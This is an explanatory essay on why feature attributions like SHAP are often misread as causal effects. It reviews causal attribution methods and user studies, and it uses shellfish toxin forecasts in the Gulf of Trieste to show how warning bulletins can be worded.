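If rain lowers the salinity, then setting rain to "true" raises the expected forecast from 0.30 to 0.46. If something else affects both rain and salinity, setting rain does not change the expected forecast. The data are identical in the two cases, so we cannot tell from the data alone which case is true.

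Heskes and colleagues' method can also split each value into a direct effect and an indirect effect that passes through other inputs. Rain's 0.08 is entirely indirect because the model never uses the rain record. Marginal values contain only direct effects, so rain's marginal value was zero.

An optional version considers only the orders in which causes come before their effects. With the graph in the top row, this would raise rain's share to 0.16 and cut salinity's to 0.04. Heskes and colleagues think it may suit inputs with a clear sequence in time, but it is fragile. In one of their examples, two inputs share the credit equally, but adding an arrow of zero strength between them gives all the credit to one.

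They tested the method on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and their model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. The marginal values for the two days were nearly the same and mostly reflected temperature. The causal values also reflected the season, so they distinguished a cool October day from a mild December one.

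Heskes and colleagues assumed only that the long-term trend comes before the season, and the season before the weather, so they did not need a complete causal graph. For variables on the same level, the analyst also has to say whether they influence one another or share a hidden cause. An official could probably provide this information for a bay, where the season affects the weather and the weather affects the water.

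Even with the right graph, a causal Shapley value describes an input's effect on the model's prediction. Heskes and colleagues write in their discussion that each contribution aims to estimate the feature's total effect on the target, but this holds only if the model captures the causal relationship correctly. If low salinity merely accompanies a plume that carries toxic algae into the bay, salinity would still receive an attribution of 0.12.

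### New tools and their limits

*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses the Shapley formula to identify which variables are responsible for confounding. For a yes-or-no treatment, it measures how far a simple comparison of treated and untreated cases is from the causal effect, then divides this bias among the other variables.

In the first river example, the risk of toxic mussels was 15 percentage points higher in high-flow weeks, although flow had no effect. Season was the only confounder, so all of that bias would be attributed to it. Ordinary SHAP values for a toxicity model would not measure each variable's contribution to the bias, because a variable can predict toxicity well without being connected to river flow.

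Brockschmidt and colleagues tested the tool on simulated data with 17 variables, and the five real confounders consistently ranked in the top five. In data from a randomized trial of HIV treatments, where confounding should be absent, the scores were close to zero. These are sensible tests, but the method assumes that the recorded variables together are enough to remove all confounding, so it cannot reveal a confounder that nobody recorded. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a variable may increase the bias in some combinations and reduce it in others.

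The variables must also describe conditions before the treatment. An analyst who included salinity or the algal count when studying river flow would be adjusting for effects of the flow, and the tool would use the result as if it were true.

*Causal discovery* is more ambitious because it tries to recover the graph from the data. One approach is convergent cross mapping, which performed poorly on seasonal flu. Jancauskas, Espinoza-Molina and Garske (2026), in *Confoundry*, use another to study how vegetation in Spain and Portugal responds to temperature, rain, evaporation and soil moisture. They divided the peninsula into about 27,000 grid cells and fitted a separate model to each cell's 20 years of monthly satellite and weather data.

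They subtracted each calendar month's average and the long-term trend, then used an algorithm that infers the direction of an effect from the random disturbances in the data. If rain affects soil moisture, the part of soil moisture that rain doesn't explain should be independent of rain. But when the analyst predicts rain from soil moisture instead, the unexplained part of rain still depends on soil moisture. This asymmetry appears only if the relationships are linear and the disturbances do not follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

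Only 54% of the cells passed the researchers' checks, most of which look for patterns that the model failed to explain. The researchers also generated 500 artificial records, each as long as the real one, from a known graph. In a typical record, the method missed about 31% of the true links, and about 14% of the links it reported were false. When it found a true link, it nearly always got the sign right.

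Jancauskas and colleagues call their maps hypotheses, not definitive proof of causality. The method assumes there are no important hidden confounders, but the data do not include irrigation, which could affect both soil moisture and vegetation. The maps show that vegetation responds relatively more to water in drier areas, which is reassuring, though many people would have guessed it. The researchers add that their results do not simulate the consequences of irrigating the land.

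The method would be hard to use in a mussel programme because it needs an unbroken monthly series for every variable. The Trieste data have so few winter toxin tests that an analyst would have to fill the gaps, which could create artificial patterns.

### A causal analysis built on an attribution

Agbehadji and Obagbuwa (2025), in *A hybrid long short-term memory with generalized additive model*, combine a forecast, an attribution and a causal analysis in a study of air pollution in Kimberley, South Africa. The attribution method is LIME, which imitates a complex model near one prediction with a simple linear one. Their procedure for each pollutant was:

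1. Train a model to predict the pollutant from the other pollutants and the weather.
2. Use LIME to find the most important input.
3. Treat the predicted pollutant as the cause and that input as the outcome.
4. Treat all the other inputs as common causes of the two.

For sulfur dioxide, LIME ranked nitrogen dioxide first, so the causal analysis estimated the effect of sulfur dioxide on nitrogen dioxide. There is little apparent reason to expect such an effect. Power stations emit both gases, so emissions are an obvious common cause, but the data do not include emissions. Wind speed is a reasonable common cause because wind disperses both gases. Ozone is not, because it forms in sunlight from reactions that involve nitrogen dioxide, so it is partly an effect of the outcome. A LIME score, high or low, cannot establish whether a variable is a common cause or an effect.

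One of the study's analyses has a known answer. It estimates the effect of nitric oxide (NO) on NOx, with nitrogen dioxide (NO2) among the variables held fixed. NOx is the sum of NO and NO2, so one more unit of NO must add one unit of NOx if the units match, but the study's estimate is 0.008.

The failure comes from the data. Agbehadji and Obagbuwa had no suitable measurements from Kimberley, so they generated 6,210 random records using summary statistics from a station at Hantam, elsewhere in the same province. They drew the values from normal distributions within each variable's minimum and maximum, and describe no step that would preserve the relationships between variables. If there was no such step, the variables are related only by chance, and no causal method could recover a real effect from them.

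The study reports p-values between 0.88 and 0.98 for its eight estimates. A high p-value usually means that the data give no evidence of an effect, but these p-values may not be from tests of the effects. Each estimate is listed with a "new effect" that is almost identical to it. DoWhy, a popular software package for causal analysis, prints results this way when it checks whether an estimate changes after, for example, a random variable is added. In that case, a high p-value means only that the estimate barely changed. Either way, the study offers no evidence that any of these pollutants affects another. Its model often predicted the generated data with smaller errors than competing models did, but that is irrelevant to whether one pollutant affects another.

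### From an attribution to a test

A high attribution can still be a reasonable place to start an investigation. Suppose an official notices river flow near the top of the Trieste ranking and wonders whether the dams upstream could help. The official and an analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Replace the input with an action and a measurable result. "River flow is important" might become "releasing a third less water in September would reduce the share of toxic tests over the next 30 days".
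2. Look for dull explanations of the ranking. Toxic mussels cannot change a river, so flow is not an effect of the outcome, but season and the choice of testing dates could both link the two.
3. Draw one causal graph for the hypothesis and another for its strongest rival, and include the variables that nobody measured.
4. Find an observation that the two graphs predict differently, such as toxicity after high flow in windy weeks. Write down in advance which result would count against the hypothesis.
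5. Test that prediction on records that played no part in the ranking, such as later years or another gulf. Choose what to hold fixed from the graph, whatever it does to the model's accuracy.
6. If the hypothesis survives, ask the dam operator for a few trial releases on randomly chosen dates, over enough seasons that one unlucky bloom cannot decide the result.

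## How readers turn attributions into causes

An official who sees "river flow" near the top of a chart and calls the dam operator has skipped that investigation. Researchers have recorded lay people making this kind of mistake in interviews and tested in an experiment whether explanations encourage it. They have also studied related mistakes, such as overrating one's understanding of a model, and tested how explanations affect officials at work.

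### Acting on the longest bar

For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 adults in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of machine learning. The participants imagined using an AI system for tasks such as selling a house or checking their risk of diabetes, and looked at cards that showed different kinds of explanation. One card showed a bar chart of feature attributions, similar to those in environmental papers.

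All the participants understood the bar chart intuitively. Some assumed the attributions were causal, usually when they wanted to improve an outcome. One person saw a longer bar for body weight than for exercise and planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym. Another liked the chart because "you could target the biggest factors".

A third participant would have focused on blood sugar and ignored calories, because blood sugar raised the predicted risk more. But what people eat affects their blood sugar, just as river flow affects salinity in the dam example.

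The bar charts caused problems, and so did another card that showed a curve of predicted diabetes risk against exercise. One participant took the curve's slope as the benefit of exercising a little more.

Jin and colleagues do not report how many people read the attributions causally. The values on the cards were placeholders, and participants had little other evidence when asked how to lower their risk, so choosing the longest bar may have been a reasonable guess rather than a firm belief. The interviews show that people make this mistake, but there was no comparison group to test whether the explanation causes it.

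### Would an office plant raise Tom's salary?

Tešić and Hahn (2022) made that comparison in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. They asked 93 people from the UK and Ireland to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants rated nine factors, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- 30 people rated the factors without hearing about any AI system.
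- 31 people learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- 32 people also received an explanation for each factor. For example, they read that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to an input that would have changed the prediction. The factors included plausible causes of a high salary, such as an advanced degree, and likely effects of one, such as renting a penthouse. Others, such as the office plant, seemed irrelevant.

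For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with it to earn more. They also rated whether they would recommend it to Tom to raise his salary. The first rating measures whether participants think the factor predicts salary, and the second measures whether they think it causes a higher one. For example, a penthouse is a good sign of a high salary, but renting one is a poor way to get a raise.

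The explanations made participants more willing to recommend acting on the factors, but did not significantly change how well they thought the factors predicted salary. Their greater willingness therefore did not come simply from thinking that the AI system had found better predictors. Recommendations to get a degree or move to another sector did not change significantly, probably because most participants already favoured them.

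The effect was small, with group membership accounting for about 3% of the variation in the recommendation ratings (eta squared = 0.03). The published figures also imply that the test treated all 837 ratings as if they came from different people, although each participant gave nine, so its p-values are only a rough guide. A second experiment with 271 new participants found the same effect, which makes the finding more credible.

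Both experiments used sentences about Tom, not SHAP charts. A sentence that begins "If Tom had owned an office plant" sounds like advice, whereas a SHAP value does not describe a change. The sentence correctly describes the model, because entering "owns an office plant" would change its output. Participants who recommended the plant confused changing the model's input with changing Tom's life.

### A note about correlation

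In the second experiment, Tešić and Hahn also tested a remedy. They used the same three conditions but gave half the participants in each an "important note". For people who received explanations, the note made three points:

- AI systems learn correlations in data.
- A factor that the system uses may be correlated with a higher salary without causing it.
- The explanations describe the correlations that the system found, "not about which factors are actually causing higher salary".

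People who saw only the prediction received the first two points, and people who heard nothing about AI received a general reminder that correlation does not imply causation. The note appeared on its own page and again before participants answered the questions.

The note worked fairly well. Among people who received explanations, it lowered the recommendation ratings (p = 0.01) to about the same level as the ratings from people who saw only the prediction. It did not significantly change their views on how well the factors predicted salary, which is ideal because the factors might well be good predictors.

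The ratings were still higher than those of people who had heard nothing about AI. In this larger experiment, the prediction alone made people more willing to recommend the factors, and the note did not significantly reduce that effect. Learning that an AI system uses an input may make the input seem worth changing. If so, a bulletin that lists a model's inputs could mislead some readers even without a ranking.

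The note also seems to have lowered ratings for almost every factor, not just the implausible ones. It may have made people more cautious in general without helping them tell causes from other predictors. A similar note on the Trieste forecast might lead an official to doubt even the well-established role of *D. fortii*.

Participants answered soon after reading the note, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would last a week or hold when a colleague copies the chart into a presentation without the note. The note's position probably mattered too, since a caveat late in a paper, like the one in the Trieste study, is much easier to miss.

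### Reading more than the chart contains

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, doubt that stating an explanation's limits is enough. They argue there are too many limits to list and readers may not understand how to apply them. Their study did not test a note stating limits, so it does not contradict Tešić and Hahn, whose note addressed one specific mistake just before people could make it.

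Xuan and colleagues showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for models that predict disease risk. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. After each explanation, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of them.

One explanation was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each input overall. Participants judged two statements, only one of which could be judged from the chart, and about 68% got that one right. The other was that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The correct answer was "cannot infer", because the bars showed how important these inputs were but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants did much worse on this statement, and those who got it wrong were more confident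 than those who got it right.

Over the whole study, "cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average. They were also more likely to read too much into explanations they found easy to understand. Warnings may therefore be more necessary on a clear bar chart than on a complicated diagram.

These mistakes were about the model, not about the causes of disease. A format that reduces them can still encourage the kind of mistake seen in the salary experiments. Xuan and colleagues asked whether readers wrongly inferred which inputs were most important, and found that people over-read counterfactual sentences the least of the four kinds of explanation. Tešić and Hahn asked what readers would do, and found that similar sentences made people more willing to recommend an office plant.

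### Feeling that one understands SHAP

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied SHAP explanations of a random forest, the same method and type of model as in the Trieste study. Their participants played private lenders. They saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default, in a table whose colours showed the SHAP values. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online without one.

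The participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points. The average ratings in the online group were:

| Stage | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.75 |
| After predicting the model's output and seeing the right answers | 3.64 |

The online participants answered an average of 2.7 of the eight test questions correctly, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing. The moderated group spent longer on the tasks but scored only slightly better, at 2.9. After the test, 72% of the online group and 63% of the moderated group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the SHAP values. The online group also ended up less sure of their understanding than before they saw any explanations.

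The low scores were not entirely the readers' fault, because SHAP values for 16 loans do not determine what the model will predict for another loan. Participants realised how little they understood only when they were tested, so an official's statement that an explanation was clear is weak evidence that the official understood it. Chromik and colleagues did not ask participants what causes people to default, and they caution that physicians or risk managers may reason very differently from the educated lay people in their study.

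Attributions may still help people judge a model. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 online workers which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. People who saw SHAP values chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% for people who saw random numbers presented as explanations. The advantage was about 9 percentage points on one version of the data but only 3 on the other. Dinu and colleagues considered the benefit marginal.

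### Would more accurate explanations help?

Developers often try to improve explanations by making them match the model more closely. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps readers. They showed 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, wavy curves that a simulated AI system had sorted into two classes based on whether one short section contained an added peak or valley. Highlighting showed participants where to look, but the researchers varied how much of it was in the right place.

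After 20 practice curves with feedback, the participants tried to predict the system's decisions on 20 more. They then described the pattern they thought it used.

| Highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the less accurate explanations were almost useless. The difference between the top two rows was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, 31 of the 51 participants described a wrong pattern, such as an overall trend in the curve. Some participants who predicted the system's decisions well also gave the wrong reason for them.

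The curves were deliberately meaningless, so participants could not use knowledge of the subject, and the highlighting did not tell them what to look for. An official reading about mussels would have more information to work with. The experiment also included no questions about real-world causes. Still, the results suggest that readers would invent their own interpretations of the SHAP values in a bulletin even if the values were perfect.

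### When an explanation contradicts an official

Of these studies, only Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, observed officials doing their jobs. The researchers introduced a model at a public employment service in the European Union to predict which newly registered people would still be unemployed a year later. Counsellors saw a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high, and could keep the rating or replace it with their own.

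The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six job centres. In three of them, 79 counsellors also saw the six inputs with the most influence according to SHAP. In the other three, 77 counsellors saw no explanation.

The model tended to rate college-educated people as higher risk, other things being equal. The counsellors seemed to believe the opposite, because those who saw no explanations often lowered these people's ratings. Wan and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when an explanation listed "college education" as a reason for a high rating.

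The analysis covered 5,728 high-risk ratings. When college education was not among the listed reasons, counsellors who saw explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who did not. When it was listed, the gap grew by another 10.4 points. Most of this extra loss came from cases where counsellors overruled the model.

Wan and colleagues suggest that the counsellors read the list as causal claims and paid too much attention to the one they disagreed with. This is plausible, but nobody asked the counsellors what they were thinking. They might have lost confidence in a model that seemed to weight college education in the wrong direction. Since the researchers randomized only six centres, differences between the centres could also explain part of the result.

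Unlike the people who came to view the office plant more favorably, these officials seem to have resisted an attribution that conflicted with their experience. They might have been right about college education in general. The data included only people who had registered as unemployed, and graduates who register may differ from other graduates. The model's pattern could therefore be useful for prediction even if a degree doesn't make it harder to find work.

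The Trieste forecast could provoke a similar reaction. An official who knows that September is the worst month for toxic mussels would see that "September" had lowered the forecast and might dismiss a correct warning as nonsense. Misreading an attribution can therefore lead officials to ignore good warnings as well as recommend useless interventions.

Wan and colleagues note that overruling a model could also improve decisions when people have information that the model lacks. For instance, an official might know that a sensor had failed that week.

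### From salaries to blooms

The experiments make it credible that some officials would mistake an attribution for a cause. But because the participants were lay people judging salaries rather than officials judging blooms, the results cannot show how many officials would do so, or how much a note would help.

Officials know more about their subject, which should protect them from absurd conclusions. In the salary experiments, explanations had little effect on people's beliefs about factors they already considered important. Tešić and Hahn expect a larger effect in unfamiliar areas, where people have weaker opinions. If they are right, an explanation could still change what an official with firm views about *D. fortii* believes about river flow or sunshine, whose effects on toxicity are much less certain.

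Expertise can also make a false cause more convincing. It is hard to imagine how an office plant could raise someone's salary, but an official can easily imagine how river water might feed a bloom. Trained researchers make this mistake too, as happened with particulate carbon in the Lake Erie study.

The decisions also differ. Tom wanted to change his salary, so every question invited a causal answer. An official deciding whether to close a harvest this week mainly needs to know whether the warning is reliable. Causal misreadings become more dangerous later, when someone uses the same chart to plan how to prevent blooms. By then, officials should have had time to consult colleagues, whereas the online participants finished in about eight minutes and had nothing at stake.

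Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could give food-safety officials the same warning in one of three forms: the forecast alone, the forecast with a SHAP chart, or the forecast with the chart and a note. They could then ask the officials how likely the mussels are to be toxic and which inputs the authority should try to change. The chart should include a known cause and an input that merely reflects the bloom. A good note would reduce support for acting on the input that reflects the bloom, but not for acting on the known cause.

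Part of this question might be answerable without a new experiment, because Tešić and Hahn published their data. Anyone could check whether their note lowered the ratings for an advanced degree as much as those for an office plant.

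## What to tell an authority that relies on the warning

An official can often act on a forecast without knowing what causes the hazard. How much a warning should include about causes depends on how the official will use it, and one bulletin may reach people who make quite different decisions.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

A forecast can protect people even if it contains no causal knowledge. FAO cites records from the early seventeenth century showing that Indigenous peoples on Canada's Atlantic coast knew blue mussels could be dangerous and would not eat them in summer. That rule's only predictor is the time of year. The rule works whether or not anyone knows which algae are responsible, as long as the toxic season stays in the same months.

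Other decisions need more:

| Decision | What the authority needs to know | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Send a sampling boat, or close a harvest for a week | How likely the mussels are to be toxic | Error rates from past seasons |
| Trust a forecast in an unusual season | Whether the model's predictors still go together with toxicity | Tests on unusual years, and knowledge of which inputs are proxies |
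| Cut nutrients or change a river's flow | What the action would do to the mussels | Experiments, natural experiments or a well-supported causal graph |
| Move a farm | Whether mussels would be safer at the new site | Toxin tests at that site, or causal evidence about what differs there |

Growers can also use forecasts made months ahead. Stoner, Economou and Brown (2024), in *Seasonal Early Warning of Impacts of Harmful Algal Blooms on Farmed Shellfish*, compared Scottish sea temperatures from January to April with the toxin level that a tenth of each site's samples exceeded that year. That level was typically 80 micrograms per kilogram, half the closure limit, when those months averaged 8 °C, and 540 when they averaged 5.5 °C.

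Stoner and colleagues do not claim to have shown that this link is causal, but they argue that it may be useful for prediction. Prediction is enough for a grower who expects a bad summer and wants to harvest early or warn customers, because the grower is not trying to change the sea temperature.

The link gives less reason to trust the forecast in a climate unlike the one in the records. Yan and colleagues warn that models may learn patterns that hold only under the conditions in their training data. Suppose cold springs merely accompany a wind pattern that brings *Dinophysis* to the coast. Warmer springs could then lower the forecast while toxin levels stayed as high as before. Stoner and colleagues tested their predictions on years left out of the training data, which is a good check on ordinary variation but can't cover conditions that have never occurred.

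An attribution can help with this kind of decision. A warning that rests mainly on a high count of *D. fortii* should be more reliable in an unusual autumn than one that rests on the month and the river, because the algae make the toxin. But FAO notes that a bloom can range from almost harmless to highly toxic, sometimes within a single event. In an unusual season, extra toxin tests are more useful than a closer reading of the attributions.

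If an authority moves a mussel farm to saltier water because high salinity lowered a forecast, it is assuming that salinity protects mussels. Hanging some mussels at the new site and testing them for a few seasons would show more directly whether they are better protected there.

### A closure that pays and a nutrient programme that fails

An invented example shows how the same attribution can be a good basis for one decision and a bad basis for another. A bay has 40 harvest weeks a year, and nitrate in the river is high in 20 of them. The mussels are toxic in 8 of the high-nitrate weeks (40%) and 1 of the low-nitrate weeks (5%). A model whose only input is the nitrate level predicts these two risks. The average risk is 22.5%, so high nitrate has a SHAP value of +0.175.

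Closing the harvest for a week costs €10,000 in delayed sales. Selling toxic mussels costs €60,000 in recalls, medical bills and lost customers, and the laboratory's results arrive too late to prevent it. A precautionary closure is therefore worthwhile when the risk is above:

10,000 / 60,000 ≈ 17%

The authority should close in high-nitrate weeks and stay open in the others.

An official sees nitrate at the top of the chart and proposes a €100,000 programme to keep nitrate low all year. The official reads the attribution as a causal effect and so expects the 5% risk to apply in all 40 weeks. That would mean two toxic weeks a year and no need for precautionary closures.

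| Policy | Closures | Toxic harvests | Programme | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never close | €0 | €540,000 | €0 | €540,000 |
| Close when nitrate is high | €200,000 | €60,000 | €0 | €260,000 |
| Nutrient programme, as the official expects | €0 | €120,000 | €100,000 | €220,000 |
| Nutrient programme, if nitrate only follows the season | €0 | €540,000 | €100,000 | €640,000 |

The programme appears to save €40,000 a year compared with the closures, but if nitrate and toxic algae merely peak in the same season, it does not prevent the algae. It also disables the warning, because nitrate no longer rises in the dangerous season. The model then predicts a 5% risk every week, and the authority never closes the harvest.

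Officials would eventually notice the positive laboratory tests, and the developer could retrain the model on other inputs. By then, the officials would have paid for the programme and some harvests would have been toxic.

If nitrate caused the toxicity, the third row would be correct. The past records, the model and the SHAP value are the same in both cases, so the official can't tell from the chart which row applies. The closure policy costs €260,000 either way.

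### Closures under EU rules

The mandatory closure depends on a measurement. The EU limit is 160 micrograms of okadaic acid equivalents per kilogram, so the laboratory converts related toxins into the equally toxic amount of okadaic acid, then adds them up. Slovenia raises its threshold to 176 to allow for measurement uncertainty, as Marzidovšek and colleagues explain, so a result of 170 would not trigger a ban there.

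Fernandes-Salvador and colleagues list four situations in which member states may sample more often than usual:

- during a toxic event
- in a period of known high risk
- when toxin-producing algae are in the water
- when a neighbouring area has toxins

If a shellfish species exceeds the limit, the authority must stop the harvest of that species in the area.

No forecast can trigger or cancel this mandatory closure, whatever its confidence level. An authority can use a forecast to bring the next test forward or to support a precautionary closure where national practice allows it.

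An authority can justify bringing a test forward on a much weaker warning than it would need for a closure. Suppose an extra test in the invented bay cost €1,000 and the result came back before the harvest. In a toxic week, the authority would pay €10,000 for a closure instead of losing €60,000, so the test would be worthwhile at any risk above 1,000 / 50,000, or 2%. The risk is above 2% even in low-nitrate weeks.

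Speed matters because routine testing can miss a sudden event. In 2013, strong westerly winds carried *Dinophysis* from the open sea to mussel farms in Shetland. According to Stoner and colleagues, toxicity rose faster than weekly sampling could detect, and people fell ill after eating the mussels. This outbreak led to a Scottish warning service that marks locations at higher risk with a traffic-light system.

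### From model output to official warning

FAO's guidance says that warnings should come from an official source and be authoritative, timely, accurate and actionable. It uses a distinction from weather forecasting between a warning and the output of a computer model, which is only "model guidance". An expert compares the available guidance with other information and decides what the warning will be.

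The guidance recommends this review even when software generates the product automatically. For instance, a model may predict that surface currents will carry a bloom away from the coast. Many harmful algae can swim up and down, and if the deeper water moves in another direction, the bloom may stay where it is. An expert who knows the species can correct the forecast before it goes out.

A warning also has to specify the predicted hazard. Growers and officials usually want to know whether the shellfish will be toxic, which a bloom forecast does not fully answer. Different users also need different versions of the warning. FAO lists easy-to-interpret results as a need of industry, while regulators need material that supports scientific advice. FAO also asks for a clear statement of uncertainty.

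Error rates are the most useful part of that statement, provided they come from a realistic test. FAO recommends a *hindcast*, in which the developer makes forecasts for past dates, using only the data available at the time of each forecast. The random split in the Trieste study doesn't meet this standard because the forest could be trained on samples collected after the ones it was predicting.

The guidance recommends involving users from the start. IOC-UNESCO's *TT-EWS report* describes workshops in Namibia that included tutorials on revising a phytoplankton bulletin with its users.

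### The September forecast as a bulletin

The published explanation of the September sample in the Gulf of Trieste is a chart of SHAP values. For a food-safety official, the same information could look like this:

> **Mussel toxin warning: September sample, Gulf of Trieste**
>
> The model forecasts a positive result in the next DSP toxin test at this farm. We recommend testing the mussels now, because only the laboratory can confirm toxicity. In tests on past records, about three in four of the model's warnings were correct, and it missed about four in ten toxic cases. False alarms are likely to be more common in real use, because the developers removed some of the hardest cases before testing. The model relied mostly on high algal counts (460 toxin-producing cells per litre, including 330 of *Dinophysis fortii*). Sunny weather also raised the forecast, while low river flow, salty water and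 the month lowered it. Laboratory experiments show that *D. fortii* makes DSP toxins and that shellfish take them up when they eat it. Nobody has established how sunshine, river flow or salinity affects toxicity in this gulf. September should not be treated as a safe month, because it has had more positive tests than any other. This bulletin should not be used to make decisions about river flow, nutrients or the location of farms.

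The bulletin gives no percentage for this sample because the published figures conflict. The model's output, corrected for the rebalanced training data, was about 27%, which is only a rough estimate. In testing, 74% of its warnings were correct, but that figure covers all warnings, including much stronger ones, and comes from an easier test.

A developer could settle this with a hindcast, by counting how many past samples that scored between, say, 0.5 and 0.65 preceded toxic mussels. If 12 of 30 did, the developer could state in the bulletin that about four in ten similar warnings had been correct, and an official could weigh that against the cost of a closure.

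The paragraph on known causes is worth including because officials need to know that the evidence for *D. fortii* as a cause is much better than the evidence for sunshine. A general caution about correlation would apply equally to both. A grower may need only the first two paragraphs.

### Phrases that mislead

Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of statement that they say have appeared in published papers and that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions. One says that a feature "caused" a prediction. Another says that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. The last says that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". Similar mistakes are easy to make in a bulletin:

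| Misleading | Accurate |
|---|---|
| River flow drives mussel toxicity. | River flow helps the model to forecast toxicity. |
| River flow matters more than rain for toxicity. | This model relied more on river flow than on rain. |
| One more unit of salinity would lower the forecast by its SHAP value. | Salinity accounts for part of the gap between this forecast and the average one. |
| September reduced the danger. | The month lowered this forecast, although September has the most positive tests. |
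| Managers should control the top-ranked inputs. | Some top-ranked inputs may be worth investigating as causes. |
| *D. fortii* is merely correlated with toxicity. | *D. fortii* produces the toxin, as laboratory experiments show. |

The last row is there because too much caution can also mislead. Causal language is fine when the writer can name the evidence.

The word "drive" is particularly easy to misread. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ML-IAM v1.0*, trained a fast imitation of the large computer models that project energy use and emissions. They use SHAP to examine "which inputs drive the predictions", which describes SHAP fairly, and they caution that SHAP values show associations and are only suggestive. But a reader who shortens the phrase to "which inputs drive emissions" has turned a statement about the program's predictions into a claim about what causes emissions.

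*Physiologically Active Vegetation Reverses Its Cooling Effect in Humid Urban Climates* (2025) predicts the heat index for each square kilometre of a city. It says that SHAP values can be averaged over neighbourhoods or cities "for policy use" and that researchers widely use them to "identify dominant drivers". SHAP values averaged over a whole city still describe the model, so they can't show by themselves what planting trees would do. A city might nevertheless read them as advice on where to plant.

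### Caveats and checks in published papers

The wording of a caveat matters as much as its presence. The caveat in the paper by Stoner and colleagues is a good example because it covers, in one sentence, what the researchers have not shown and what the result is still useful for. It also appears right next to the temperature result. The Trieste study's caveat doesn't specify which decisions it affects.

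*Which Site, and When* (2026), which tries to predict glacial lake bursts, landslides and ice floods in the Himalayas, warns that "attribution alone proves nothing" and describes a test that deletes the top-ranked inputs and retrains the model. If the model performs just as well without them, the researchers do not believe the attribution.

Deleting an input and retraining the model is a sensible way to find out whether a forecast needs that input, but it doesn't test causation. In the invented bay, deleting nitrate would leave the model with no inputs and destroy its skill, even if nitrate had no effect on the mussels. A model can also keep its skill after a real cause is deleted, because the retrained model may get the same information from a correlated input. Even then, the original model may well have relied on the deleted input, since retraining produces a different model.

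As a precaution before training, Shin and colleagues asked experts to sort 1,624 variables into inputs and outputs, so that the model would not, for example, use coal consumption to predict emissions. Environmental researchers could similarly mark every input in their monitoring data that the hazard itself can change. This would have flagged the particulate carbon in the Lake Erie models. It doesn't deal with common causes such as season.

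### The ten-item checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for any study that reports attributions. The Trieste paper, which came out before the checklist, shows what it would add:

| Item | What to report | In the Trieste paper |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model and the output it explains | A random forest's confidence in a positive test |
| R2 | What counts as an input, and how the chart displays it | All 14 inputs, including a total count that overlaps with the species counts |
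| R3 | The reference cases for the comparison | A base value of 0.33, but not the cases behind it |
| R4 | The value function | Not stated |
| R5 | The method of combining or sampling inputs | TreeExplainer, an algorithm for tree-based models |
| R6 | Which mathematical properties the method has | Not stated |
| R7 | Approximations, randomness and uncertainty | 100 repeats for accuracy, but an explanation of one typical forest |
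| R8 | A check that attributions change when someone randomises the model or the labels | None |
| R9 | A measure of how faithful or stable the attributions are | None |
| R10 | Known ways the method can fail in this setting | A general caveat about correlation |

Items R4 and R7 would have helped most with the puzzling "September" value. Its sign could depend on the value function and on which forest the researchers happened to explain.

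The checklist is much weaker on causation. None of its items covers whether an input causes the outcome, results from it or stands in for something else. Sarpong and Commey discuss causal misreading at length and include it in their table of failure modes, so a careful author might mention it under R10. But the R10 entry in their own worked example, a credit risk model, doesn't mention it. The entry reports that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated (0.71) and that the method understates their joint effect. A lender could read that fully compliant report and still conclude that raising a customer's income by a given amount would lower their risk of default.

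It would also help to state, for each top-ranked input, whether evidence from outside the model shows that it causes the outcome, and to name that evidence. For the Trieste model, the entry for *D. fortii* would cite the feeding experiment, and river flow would be marked "plausible, not established". These few lines would give whoever writes the bulletin most of what they need.

Sarpong and Commey wrote the checklist for authors and reviewers, and they offer it as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. Sending an official the completed form instead of a bulletin would be a mistake.

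### Will caveats go unread or weaken trust?

Busy officials may skip a caveat, and colleagues may copy a chart without it. The note that Tešić and Hahn tested did reduce causal advice, but participants could hardly miss it, and a sentence in a methods section is much easier to overlook. A limitation is less likely to be lost if writers put it in the claim itself, as in "The model relied on river flow, which may only reflect the season," than if they put it in a footnote.

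Timing the reminder about confounding may help too. It is more useful on the first page of a proposal to regulate the river than months earlier, when an official is closing a harvest in September and probably doesn't need it.

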